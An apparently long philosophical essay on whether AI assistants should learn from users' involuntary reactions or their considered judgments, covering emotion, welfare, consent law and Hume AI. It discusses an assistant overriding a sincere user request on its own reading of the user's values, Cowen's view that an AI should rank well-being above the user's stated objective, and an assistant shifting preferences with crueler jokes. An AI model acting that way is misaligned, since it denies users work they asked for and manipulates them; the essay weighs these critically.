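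Amusement is harder to classify. People sometimes stay amused by something they have decided isn't funny, but their amusement then seems to conflict with their judgment in a way that a startle would not. In *An Ethics of Amusement*, Mobley (2021) observes that people often hold one another responsible for what they find funny. She argues that amusement is an emotion and that people are responsible for their emotions insofar as they have some agency over them. If so, a friend could fairly ask the user to account for the laugh. But the user might answer "I shouldn't have laughed," accepting responsibility for the reaction without approving of the joke.

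The difference between asking for reasons and looking for causes also affects how one treats a person. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson contrasts ordinary involvement with other people and what he calls the objective attitude, which treats someone as a case to be managed, cured or trained. He thinks that if one's attitude toward a person is wholly objective, one can't reason with them, and can at most pretend to. Developers who adjusted the assistant to the laugh and ignored the remark would take something like this attitude, since they would use what moves the user and disregard what the user says about it. Strawson accepts that people can sometimes take the objective attitude toward normal adults, as an aid to policy or out of curiosity, so merely studying someone's laughter needn't be disrespectful.

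Strawson also makes it harder to draw a sharp line between reactions and judgments. He describes resentment and gratitude as natural human reactions that rest on a demand for goodwill from others. Someone might get angry at the assistant's joke without deciding to, but their anger could still express an objection, so it would be a mistake to treat it like a startle just because both are involuntary.

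### Funny jokes and acceptable jokes

A joke can amuse people without deserving to, and it can deserve amusement without being acceptable to tell. D'Arms and Jacobson (2000) explain the first distinction in *The moralistic fallacy*. They say an emotion is fitting when it accurately presents its object as having certain evaluative features, so fear fits what is dangerous and amusement fits what is funny. As Yao recounts, they hold that whether an emotion is fitting is logically distinct from whether it is morally proper. Concluding that a joke isn't funny because it would be wrong to be amused by it is an example of what they call the moralistic fallacy.

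Developers who train AI systems on laughter risk concluding that a joke is acceptable because it is funny. If a user laughs at a joke but later objects to its cruelty, relabeling the joke as unfunny would also be a mistake, because a system trained on that label would learn something false about humor.

The philosopher Berys Gaut also distinguishes amusement from laughter. He describes a man called Joe, who does funny things unintentionally and has a fragile ego. It may be fine to be amused by Joe but wrong to laugh at him.

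But Gaut holds a form of comic moralism, the view that immorality makes a joke less funny. *Beyond a Joke* defends his argument against Noël Carroll's criticism, on the grounds that people can be amused only by what they appraise as benign. If this is right, a genuinely amused laugh involves a small judgment, made at the time, that the joke is harmless, which would make the laugh somewhat better evidence of approval than a mere reflex.

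Experiments by the psychologists McGraw and Warren suggest that the judgment may be divided. In five studies, moral violations that seemed benign tended to produce laughter and amusement as well as disgust. Seeing the same act as both wrong and not wrong helped to explain the laughter. The user may therefore have felt that the joke was wrong even while laughing, in which case the remark expressed a part of the original response that the microphone didn't pick up.

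### When reflection goes wrong

People can also approve of something because someone manipulated them. In a footnote, Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted, and suggests that the addict and the other person may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. One can accept this and still deny that the manipulator can justify himself by citing the addict's contentment. Suppose an assistant told slightly crueler jokes each week until the user enjoyed them and was glad to enjoy them. The user's approval might be sincere, but the developers could hardly rely on it, because their own system had produced it.

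Sometimes no one intends the influence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on work by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum to argue that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them, including in oppressive or addictive environments. Someone who grew up with mockery might sincerely defend it as a sign of affection. Watson's account excludes attitudes that rest only on upbringing, but people can come to believe in what they were brought up with, and it then counts among their values. The practical identities Korsgaard describes often come from upbringing too.

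The wording of a question can influence considered answers too. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the finding that people view a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the probabilities are identical. They conclude that asking people about their preferences helps to form those preferences. Even after careful thought, a user might give different answers to "Should I stop making cruel jokes?" and "Should I censor my sense of humor?"

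One response is to appeal to what people would endorse if they were better informed. In the 1980s, Peter Railton held that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want them to want in their actual circumstances. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk but doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids. In the joke example, the user may have objected because they thought the colleague would be hurt. If the colleague tells the same jokes about himself, an informed version of the user might not object.

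David Sobel argued in 1994 that such an advisor may be impossible. To compare the lives open to a person, the advisor would have to know what each is like from the inside, but experiencing some lives changes what the others are like. Someone who remembers a dozen other ways of living can't experience a sheltered life as a sheltered person does. On a smaller scale, an advisor who already knows every joke can't be surprised by one.

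The theory is also hard to apply because nobody can consult the advisor. Developers would have to estimate what the informed user would want, and they could then use a theory meant to correct people's mistakes to overrule the actual user whenever the estimate differed from the remark. This objection has less force against Railton's theory as he intended it, as an account of what is good for people. One can agree that an informed self would know better what is good for the user and still think that the actual user should decide how an assistant speaks to them, which is closer to a question of consent.

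### How alignment researchers have used these ideas

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combined many of these ideas in a critique of what they call preferentism, which includes the view that an AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies that person's preferences. They object that the word "preference" can refer to wanting, liking or approving, and that it leaves out why someone prefers one thing to another. In their account, people build preferences out of reasons and values, using concepts such as humor and health that both describe and evaluate things.

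Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options separately under each relevant concept, then weighs those evaluations against each other as far as the context allows, and finally decides. For the cruel joke, the user might rate it highly for humor and poorly for kindness, and conclude that kindness matters more when the target is a colleague. The laugh would be evidence only of how the user rated the joke's humor, while the user would be expressing the outcome of the weighing in the remark. A person may sometimes be unable to rank the options, and the researchers think a system should then leave the preference incomplete rather than invent one.

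Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favor models that treat people as thinking sensibly with limited time and attention, and that give more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation. This is a reason to treat the remark as better evidence than the laugh, but it doesn't by itself give the remark authority. They don't make a person's reflective endorsement the final standard either. They consider ideal-observer theories hard to put into practice, and think informed preferences are only a partial solution because people's values can change without becoming better informed.

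Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that a general-purpose assistant should meet standards for a good assistant that society would have to agree on. It would recognize that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, let those values change without manipulating them, and respect other people. It would probably stop telling the cruel jokes, partly because of the user's remark and partly because of the colleague. But an assistant that puts values before requests might also refuse a user who asks for another cruel joke, on the grounds that the user doesn't really approve of them. If it has misjudged the user's values, it would be overriding a sincere request while claiming to act on the user's behalf. They do say that a good assistant should be uncertain about people's values and respect their autonomy, which should make it hesitate to refuse on those grounds.

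A follow-up paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), criticizes attempts to correct preferences for bias or missing information, because deciding what counts as full information, or which circumstances distort a choice, requires a view about what is good for people that the preferences themselves don't provide. Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent values in a more structured way, so that they can distinguish value changes a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. One sign of improvement is that the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. A user who moves from wanting the assistant to be funny to wanting it to be funny without mocking people who are struggling might meet this test. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such approaches are still mostly theoretical.

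Other recent work gives reflection a narrower role or raises doubts about it. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to influence people's values only in ways those people reflectively endorse, but they don't treat endorsement as sufficient, since they also require that the changes be well grounded in evidence and protected against manipulation. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects aggregated preferences as a target even when they are coherent, and appeals to the AI that people would want on reflection, which it describes as accurate rather than flattering. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, accepts much of the case against relying on preferences, but warns that community deliberation about values requires supporting social infrastructure and could worsen existing inequalities.

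*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a way to collect considered judgments for training. A language model talks with users to help them work out what they value, and the results guide how an AI agent should act. The paper cites consumer research in which people gave more stable answers after being prompted to think about trade-offs. But a stable answer isn't necessarily the user's own. As Edelman and colleagues point out, after a long conversation with an AI system it is hard to tell what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted. If the assistant had asked an hour after the joke whether the user would prefer kinder humor, a yes would have been deliberate, but the idea would have come from the assistant.

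## Arguments for giving reactions authority of their own

If a question can influence a user's answer, a laugh that came before the question may seem more trustworthy than the answer. Some psychologists and philosophers have gone further, arguing that considered judgments are often poor guides, that feelings are what make a life good or bad, and that a feeling can be wiser than the principle it conflicts with. Developers could use any of these claims to defend training on reactions, and one company has built products on a similar idea.

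### When thinking makes answers worse

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams. Experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote about why they chose their major. Then everyone rated the jams. The average correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 among students who hadn't analyzed the jams, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.11 among those who had. Wilson and Schooler argue that people don't know exactly why they like a jam, so they list whatever is easy to put into words and then adjust their opinion to fit the list.

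A 1993 study by Wilson and other colleagues used the students' own satisfaction as the standard, rather than the taste of experts, which students needn't share. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first explained their preferences were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a related problem in the ratings that developers use to train assistants. They searched two datasets for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice, and counted a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. This was true of 20% of the pairs in PRISM, where people score chatbots' replies, and 36% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on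 three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a reworded version.

The researchers looked more closely at 44 cases in which someone had given the same reply very different scores. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no opinion but feel they must give one. In another 14, they thought people had constructed a preference on the spot from whatever struck them. The errors in PluriHarms did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters judged requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did, and excluding the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

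A laugh avoids some of these difficulties, because nobody has to word a question or press for an answer. It may also be better evidence of someone's considered view than their hasty rating. The invented user described earlier would approve of 40% of the assistant's jokes on reflection, and a laugh raised the probability of approval to 57%. If the same user taps a thumbs-up after 70% of the jokes they would approve of and 50% of the others, a thumbs-up raises the probability only to 48%. In that case, a developer who could have just one of the two signals should choose the laugh.

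Even here, the developer wants the laugh because it helps to predict the user's considered view. The jam experiment doesn't favor involuntary reactions either, because both groups gave deliberate ratings. Wilson and Schooler compared ratings that followed an explanation with ratings that didn't, so their result is a reason to ask people what they think without demanding that they justify it. Jam also gives people less to think about, since what matters is mostly how it tastes. Whether an assistant should mock a colleague depends partly on the colleague, and thinking may remind the user of facts they overlooked while laughing.

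Reactions would also do badly on some of the tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose for genuine preferences, such as giving the same response on another occasion. A joke is seldom as funny the second time, and people find it harder to keep a straight face when someone else is laughing. The researchers recommend keeping deliberate ratings and checking them for consistency. They also worry that a health assistant could learn to give patients what they rate as comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. An assistant that learned from relieved faces would be at least as likely to do this.

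### If welfare is how life feels

Some philosophers think a person's life goes well to the extent that it feels good from moment to moment. On this view, a later verdict matters mainly as a report of earlier feelings, and it can be inaccurate. Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues demonstrated this in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), in which 32 students held a hand in painfully cold water in two trials. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other, with the other hand, began the same way but continued for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful but less so. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

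Kahneman's explanation was that people judge a past experience largely by its worst moment and its end, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. He and two economists, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, later proposed measuring an experience by adding up how it felt throughout:

U = ∫ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is how good or bad the person feels at time t, in seconds, and the integral covers the whole experience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first minute feels like −8 throughout, and the extra half minute averages −6 and finishes at −5. The short trial totals −480 and the long one −660, so the long one is worse. But a student who remembers each trial as the average of its worst and last moments would score the short one −8 and the long one −6.5, and pick the long one.

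The user's remark about the joke, made an hour later, was also a judgment from memory. Perhaps the user enjoyed ten minutes of cruel jokes, then felt ashamed for a few seconds, and the shame changed how they remembered the whole conversation. A camera that recorded the user's smiles would give developers a moment-by-moment estimate of u(t) without interrupting the conversation. If welfare is the sum of these moments, the smiles seem to deserve more weight than the remark.

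The students in the cold-water experiment, however, deliberately reported their pain by adjusting a dial as they felt it, so Kahneman could compare those reports with their later choice without interpreting anyone's face. Smiles are a much less direct measure of feeling, as the judo champions who didn't smile show. The students presumably wanted less pain and misjudged which trial had less of it, but the user who asks for no more cruel jokes may remember well how amusing they were, and may object for the colleague's sake.

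People also disagree about whether welfare consists only of feelings. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. Kahneman came to think that an account of well-being must include what people want as well as how they feel. A medical trial suggests one reason memories matter. In 2003, Kahneman and colleagues reported on 682 colonoscopy patients. For some of them, doctors left the instrument in place for a few extra minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients had more discomfort in total, but they remembered the procedure as less unpleasant and were somewhat more likely to come back for another.

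Feelings matter on almost any account of welfare, including feelings that a person disapproves of. If the assistant stops telling cruel jokes, the user loses some enjoyment, and that loss matters. But it doesn't follow that developers may decide for the user that the loss is too great.

### When a feeling is better than a principle

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has learned that helping an enslaved man to escape is a kind of theft. He sets out to turn in his friend Jim, but when two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he tells them the man is white. Afterward he thinks he was weak and did wrong. If Huck's own position is whatever he endorses on reflection, as Frankfurt and Korsgaard might suggest, then he seems to hold that Jim should go back to slavery.

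In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral praise for what he does. She reads his reluctance as more than squeamishness. On the river, he has come to see that Jim has hopes and fears much like his own, and he responds to Jim as a person even though this goes against his principles. People can act for good reasons without recognizing them as good, and when their reactions conflict with their deliberate judgments, the judgments may be wrong.

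The same point applies to the assistant if the original example is reversed. Suppose a user winces at each cruel joke about the colleague but says the jokes are fine, because people who fail a driving test four times should toughen up. The wince could come from sympathy that the user's opinions about toughness rule out. In that case, a developer who trained only on the stated approval would miss the better part of the user's response.

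But unendorsed feelings can also be worse than the principles they conflict with. Someone who sincerely believes in racial equality may tense up when a Black stranger sits down beside them, and they should act on the principle, not the feeling. Telling this case from Huck's requires knowing whether the feeling responds to something that matters morally, which a recording of the reaction doesn't show.

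Arpaly is also asking whether Huck deserves credit for his own action, which is a different question from what someone else should do in response to his feelings. If Huck had ordered a robot to row Jim back to the slave hunters, and the robot had noticed his distress and refused, the refusal would be right. But it would be just as right if Huck had given the order cheerfully, because Jim has a claim to be free. Huck's distress might help the robot notice that something was wrong, but the robot wouldn't need his permission, spoken or involuntary, to refuse.

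### Disgust as a warning

Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, wrote *The Wisdom of Repugnance* in 1997, soon after scientists announced they had cloned a sheep. Many people were revolted by the idea of cloning humans, and Kass thought revulsion in such cases could be "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that people can't fully put into words. He asked whether anyone could fully justify the horror people feel at incest between father and daughter, or at eating human flesh, and whether failing to do so would make the horror suspect. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he put the burden of argument on those who would dismiss widespread repugnance as superstition.

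Giving reactions authority of their own could be useful to developers. Suppose they offer an assistant that imitates the voices of dead relatives, and many users recoil when they first hear it, although they had agreed to try it and can't say what is wrong. It would be reckless to ignore the reaction just because users can't explain it, since they may have noticed a harm missing from the developers' list.

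Martha Nussbaum rejected Kass's view in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She argued that disgust is mainly about contamination and reminders that humans are animals who decay and die. Disgust responds poorly to evidence about danger. In experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, people didn't want to drink juice after he had dipped a sterilized cockroach in it. People also project disgust onto groups, and Nussbaum describes how societies have portrayed Jews, women, gay men and members of low castes as dirty or contaminating. Many who felt this disgust would have called it widespread and hard to explain, the features Kass found significant.

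Nussbaum thinks anger is a better basis for law than disgust, because an angry person usually claims that someone has done harm, and other people can check whether this is true. If a user gets angry at the joke about the driving test, developers can ask who was harmed. If a user recoils from a story about two men kissing, the reaction may be only prejudice. An assistant that learned to avoid whatever made its users recoil would end up avoiding stories about gay people. Kass is right that an unexplained reaction can be worth investigating, but Nussbaum's examples are a good reason to investigate it before acting on it.

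### Hume AI's attempt to put emotions first

Alan Cowen, who led the study of facial expressions in six million videos, founded Hume AI in 2021 after working at Google. The company is named after the philosopher David Hume, who held that reason is the slave of the passions. One of its guiding principles is that algorithms should be guided by people's emotions in order to serve their preferences. In *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*, Cowen illustrates this with a child who keeps asking "why?", such as why people go to work and why they need money. He writes that the answers eventually come down to what brings people joy or amusement and what leaves them sad or regretful. According to Hume AI's *Go beyond language*, human values are found in signals such as sarcastic tones, sighs and awkward laughter.

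This is a reasonable argument for paying attention to emotions, but not for giving the laugh more weight than the remark. David Hume held that passions can be calm as well as violent, and that people often mistake the calm ones for reason. He used "strength of mind" to mean that the calm passions prevail over the violent ones. On his account, the user's wish to be kind to a colleague would be a passion. So would regret, which is on Cowen's own list and which people usually feel only after thinking back.

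In *Hume CEO Alan Cowen on Creating Emotionally Aware AI*, an interview recorded in December 2023 for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Cowen described how Hume trained its systems. The company recruited hundreds of thousands of people to talk, act and react to things, and asked them to report their own feelings and judge other people's. It assigned the tasks at random so that a model wouldn't, for example, associate an expression with women because women had more often been in situations that called for it. The company used these reports to train models to measure expressions in faces and voices. It then inserted the measurements between the words of recorded conversations and trained existing language models on the result, so that they learned which words tend to produce which expressions.

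The next step used reinforcement learning. Cowen said that people's reactions on video could be the reward that trains a language model to give answers that leave people satisfied instead of frustrated. With regular users, the company could track the effects over days. He contrasted this with RLHF, which he said doesn't scale. Hume AI likewise promised a system that improved by learning from users' reactions and "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction" in *Emotional intelligence for any application*, a product page for its voice assistant, the Empathic Voice Interface, but didn't explain there how a reaction became a reward.

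Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, calls the technique "reinforcement learning from human expression" but describes it as refining outputs according to the preferred qualities of a human voice. Hume AI described the training of a later version, EVI 3, in similar terms. If "preferred" means that listeners said which voices they liked, this part of the training relied on deliberate approval rather than involuntary reactions.

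Hume AI was more cautious about interpreting expressions than its slogans might suggest. Its *About the Science* warns developers that expressions "aren't direct windows into the human mind" and that developers shouldn't treat the company's labels as direct inferences about what someone feels. The company also required commercial customers to follow the ethics guidelines of the Hume Initiative, whose committee included Cowen and Dacher Keltner. The Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* objects to training systems on engagement, because people also engage with things out of outrage, envy or compulsion.

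The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* would therefore stop an algorithm from provoking laughter to keep people in an app. Developers may decide to increase laughter, but they must make that decision themselves, based on evidence about users' well-being. The Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* calls self-reports the most direct measure and expressions a proxy to weigh alongside them. Expressions are useful because developers can record them often and people are less able to use them to flatter themselves. But the guidelines also say that "we are not always better off smiling," since people may want a film to horrify them. Under these rules, laughter at the cruel joke would be one piece of evidence about whether such jokes were good for the user.

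The guidelines also call the people a system affects the best judges of whether it serves their well-being, and give them the right to stop using it. Cowen's position in the interview is hard to reconcile with this. He said that an AI system should put well-being above every other objective, including the one its user gave it, and that optimizing for long-term well-being is the solution to the alignment problem. He was thinking partly of users who ask for something that would hurt other people, and of systems that do what a user asked in a way the user would regret. His definition of well-being includes satisfaction with life, which is itself a reflective judgment, so he wasn't proposing to maximize smiles. But if the system predicted that the user would be happier with the cruel jokes, his rule would still let that prediction override the user's remark.

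Cowen and several engineers left for Google DeepMind in January 2026 under a licensing agreement, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026). Hume AI now mainly sells data and evaluations to developers of voice AI. In late 2026, its products included a model that answers questions about a recording, based on the judgments of human listeners, and a service in which trained raters assess voice systems, according to Hume AI's *Introducing the first audio-native decision model*. The company also runs VoiceEQ, which benchmarks voice systems using both objective measurements and human judgments.

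Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* argues that a reward for emotional quality should rest on reliable, large-scale human judgments. It also argues that developers should keep this reward separate from the reward for completing a task, so that a system can't make up for upsetting a customer by closing the case. This differs considerably from using users' reactions as the reward, because the raters' judgments are deliberate. However, a rater who finds the assistant's delivery warm and well timed can't tell the developers whether a particular user wants to hear jokes about a colleague.

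### Evidence, welfare or authority

One test of whether any of these arguments gives reactions authority is whether the reason for acting would remain if the inference behind it were wrong. A massage robot should stop when its user cries out, because the user is probably in pain. If the user was actually shouting at a football match on television, that reason disappears. But if the user says "stop," the robot should stop even if every sensor indicates that the user is enjoying the massage.

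By this test, the research on jam and ratings concerns evidence, since it gives developers reason to trust some deliberate answers less and, in some cases, to trust reactions more. Kahneman's work supports the claim that feelings count toward welfare even when people misremember or disapprove of them, but developers still have to infer those feelings from reactions. Huck's sympathy and Kass's repugnance may be evidence of moral reasons that a person hasn't managed to put into words. Kass comes closest to giving reactions authority, since he would let a widespread repugnance stand until someone argues against it. But he would do so because he thinks it probably contains wisdom, and Nussbaum's examples weaken that assumption.

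A developer can give reactions authority without having an argument for it. If training rewards an assistant for every smile, the smiles change its behavior without anyone asking what each one meant or whether the user would agree. The argument for relying on reactions is stronger for people who can't give a verdict, such as infants, because a reaction may be the best guide to what they need. Even then, a parent tries to find out why a baby is crying, and sometimes goes ahead with a vaccination despite the crying.

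## Consent, refusal and the law on reading reactions

A nurse may vaccinate a crying baby because the parents have consented on the baby's behalf. Adults usually consent for themselves, which permits acts that would otherwise wrong them, such as giving them an injection or borrowing their car. Other people may rely on an adult's consent without deciding whether it was wise. If a laugh could be consent, developers could rely on it in the same way.

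### Agreeing to be read

Developers have to ask whether a person agreed to have their reactions read and, separately, whether a reaction amounts to agreeing to what the system did. Suppose the user of the joking assistant had once ticked a box that let it listen for laughter and learn from it. The user agreed to the recording, but not to cruel jokes about a colleague, just as a patient who lets a doctor take blood hasn't agreed to whatever treatment the doctor chooses after seeing the results. A user might also love the jokes and still be angry to learn that software was scoring their laughter.

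A user could connect the two by telling the assistant, "Use my laughs to choose my jokes." The laughs would then have some authority, but only because the user had chosen to give it to them. A patient who tells a physiotherapist, "Stretch my stiff leg until I wince," does something similar. The arrangement would be valid only if the user understood what their laughs would change. The user could also cancel it, and the remark an hour after the joke would do so, at least for jokes of that kind. The user couldn't agree on behalf of the colleague, or of strangers who might hear similar jokes from the same model.

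### Whether consent happens in the mind

*The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) compares consent to magic because a person can remove a barrier to someone else's action with a mere nod. Philosophers disagree about whether the nod creates consent or only reports it. Heidi Hurd thinks that consenting to another person's act means intending that they do it. Larry Alexander thinks it means deciding to give up one's complaint against the act. On both accounts, consent is a state of mind, and words or gestures only let other people know about it.

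Suppose you decide that your neighbor may borrow your bicycle, but the neighbor takes it before you can say so. On the mental view, the neighbor hasn't wronged you, because you had already consented, but may still deserve blame for taking the risk. Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, accept that promises require communication but deny that consent does.

They were replying to Tom Dougherty, who argued in 2015 that consent requires public behavior and that, when the stakes are high, this behavior must communicate the consent. David Owens also treats consent as a communicative act, in which a person intentionally conveys that they are hereby giving permission. Hurtig quotes a strong version of the view from John Kleinig, who held that the moral relations between two people don't change until such an act occurs. One argument for this view is that consent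 settles what people may do to each other, so both should be able to tell whether it exists. If you had only made a private decision about the bicycle, your neighbor couldn't have known whether taking it was allowed.

Whether consent requires communication or is an attitude affects how people judge rules that require a clear "yes" before sex. *Why communication is needed for consent* (2016), a blog post about Dougherty's article, explains that if Dougherty is right that communication is needed, these rules do little more than turn a moral requirement into policy. If consent is an attitude, the rules require more than morality does, to reduce the risk of mistakes.

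An involuntary laugh isn't consent, whether consent is a mental state or a communicative act. Laughing at a joke doesn't amount to intending that the assistant tell it, or to deciding to give up any complaint about it. A person might make such a decision while laughing, but then the decision would be the consent and the laugh would at most be evidence of it. The laugh isn't a communicative act either. It may reveal amusement, as a blush may reveal embarrassment, but the person didn't produce it to tell the assistant anything.

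### Lingering on a video

Captured attention seems a better candidate for consent, because people can consent by doing nothing. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, discusses whether citizens consent to a government merely by living under it. He starts with a company chairman who proposes moving the next board meeting and asks for objections. Everyone stays silent. Simmons thinks the members have really consented, and that their consent is "tacit" only because they expressed it by silence. He sets five conditions for treating silence as consent.

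A person's feed shows a video of a street fight. They watch for 40 seconds without touching the screen, and the app begins to show them more fights. Have they tacitly consented to this?

Simmons first requires that the situation clearly call for consent and that the person know this. The board members know that the chairman is asking them something, but the viewer thinks they are just watching a video. Even if the terms of service mention that viewing time affects the feed, nothing on the screen tells the viewer that watching for the next 40 seconds is a decision.

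The person must also have a definite period in which to object, and know how to do it. Viewers of a feed aren't told of any such period. Some apps have a "not interested" button, but a viewer who doesn't know that watching a fight leads the app to show more fights has no reason to look for it. Third, the person must be able to tell when it becomes too late to object. If the app registers interest after, say, six seconds, the viewer has passed the deadline without knowing there was one.

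Lingering on a video comes closer to meeting the fourth condition, that objecting be reasonably easy. Simmons's counterexample is a board whose members can dissent only by doing a back handspring, whereas a viewer can skip a video with one flick of the thumb. Skipping may be harder for someone who finds violence difficult to look away from and has to resist it dozens of times an evening. Lingering also meets the last condition, that objecting not have extremely bad consequences, because the viewer loses almost nothing by skipping.

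Lingering therefore fails the first three conditions, mostly because the viewer doesn't know what the app is doing. A designer could correct this by having the app pause the video and display a message that it will show more fights if the viewer keeps watching and fewer if they swipe. A viewer who read the message and kept watching might well have consented. Simmons accepts that almost any act can express consent given suitable conventions, but he insists that the person must give consent intentionally and knowingly. A message couldn't turn a startle into consent, because the person has no chance to withhold it.

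T. R. Edward challenges the requirement of intention with the example of a board member who stops listening well before the chairman announces the new date. The member's silence looks like everyone else's, and the company may reasonably hold them to that date. If that counts as consent, a person can consent without meaning to. But the member was responsible for paying attention to a procedure in which silence has an agreed meaning, and the person watching the fight never joined one.

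Simmons also distinguishes a sign of consent from an act that merely implies consent. An act can imply consent in three ways, each with a counterpart among the arguments for learning from reactions. One is by showing that the person would have consented if asked. A laugh might show this, but that wouldn't amount to permission, just as a landlord can't enter a flat merely because the tenant would probably have said yes. Another is by making no sense unless the person is prepared to consent, as when someone gives a long speech about how foolish it would be to refuse. A laugh doesn't commit anyone to a position as such a speech does.

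Finally, an act may bind a person as if they had consented. Simmons gives the example of someone who joins a baseball game and may then have to accept the umpire's decisions. He suspects that John Locke had something like this in mind when he claimed that people consent to a government by traveling on its roads. A platform could similarly argue that people who enjoy a free, personalized feed can't fairly complain that it measures what they watch. Even if this is right, it only justifies the measuring, not treating each lingering look as endorsement of what was on the screen.

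### Bodily arousal

A person's body can respond sexually when they don't feel aroused. Meredith Chivers and colleagues (2010) combined 132 laboratory studies in which researchers measured people's genital responses and asked how aroused they felt. The average correlation between the two was 0.66 for men and 0.26 for women. Some of the mismatch between response and report may come from the measuring instruments or from reluctance to report arousal.

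A 2004 review by Roy Levin and Willy van Berlo concluded that people sometimes respond physically during sexual assault, and that such a response doesn't indicate consent. Survivors may need to hear this, because some feel guilty about how their bodies reacted. Even if physical responses closely matched felt arousal, they wouldn't show consent. Someone may feel strongly aroused and still refuse, and they are entitled to have others respect the refusal.

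### Signs of resistance

Reactions can matter more as signs of objection than as signs of approval. England and Wales allow some research on people who can't consent to it, for example because of severe dementia. An ethics body must approve the project, and the researchers must consult someone who cares for the person or takes an interest in their welfare. Section 33 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also bars researchers from doing anything to which the person appears to object, "whether by showing signs of resistance or otherwise." The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* tell researchers to respect any signs of resistance.

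Suppose a participant enjoys a memory test but pulls her arm away from a needle. The researchers must not take the blood sample, though they may be able to go on with the test. If she indicates in any way that she wants to leave the project, they must withdraw her without delay. Researchers may override an apparent objection only to something meant to protect her from harm or reduce pain. They may also continue a treatment if stopping it would put her health at significant risk.

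The researchers don't have to establish that the participant understands the study or has a reason for objecting, since an apparent objection is enough. This comes close to giving a reaction authority. Her evident enjoyment has no corresponding power, and doesn't make the project lawful if the ethics body hasn't approved it. The same section also bars researchers from doing anything contrary to an earlier statement of hers that they know about and that she hasn't withdrawn. If she said years ago that she never wanted to take part in brain scans, her calm in the scanner wouldn't cancel that statement.

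The asymmetry makes sense for research, which mainly benefits other people. Section 33 requires researchers to assume that the participant's interests outweigh those of science and society. If they mistake a twitch for resistance, they lose some data, whereas the opposite mistake forces a frightened person through a procedure that may not benefit her.

### Contentment and earlier wishes

The decision is harder when ignoring either the reaction or the earlier wish could seriously harm the person. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student had described her as one of the happiest people he had known. She painted much the same picture every day and enjoyed simple food. Dworkin imagined that, before her illness, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening condition if she developed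 dementia. Should doctors let her die of a treatable infection?

Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal, from critical interests, which concern what would make one's life good as a whole. He thought Margo could no longer form views about her critical interests, so her earlier views still stood. Treating her would therefore violate her autonomy, however much she was enjoying herself. He allowed that people might have other good reasons to treat her, but they could not claim to be respecting her autonomy.

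Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that this gives too much power to a document. People often sign such documents knowing little about dementia, and they may be wrong about what it will be like for them. Many also take life as it comes and don't think of it as a story that needs the right ending. Margo can't reconsider the document in light of how her life has turned out. Dresser thought doctors and the law should protect a patient who enjoys her life now.

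Neither of them treats Margo's contentment as consent. For Dresser, it is evidence that living is good for Margo, which gives others a reason to keep her alive. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took a third position in 1999, arguing that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things after they can no longer plan their lives. If so, caregivers should look for convictions as well as pleasure, and the patient may have a current view to weigh against the document she signed earlier.

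Unlike Margo, a user who asked the assistant to stop making cruel jokes can still think about that request and change it. If they laugh at another cruel joke next week, the assistant can ask whether they have changed their mind. Dresser's argument for giving present feelings priority over an earlier judgment therefore does not necessarily favor the laugh over the request.

### The Dutch euthanasia case

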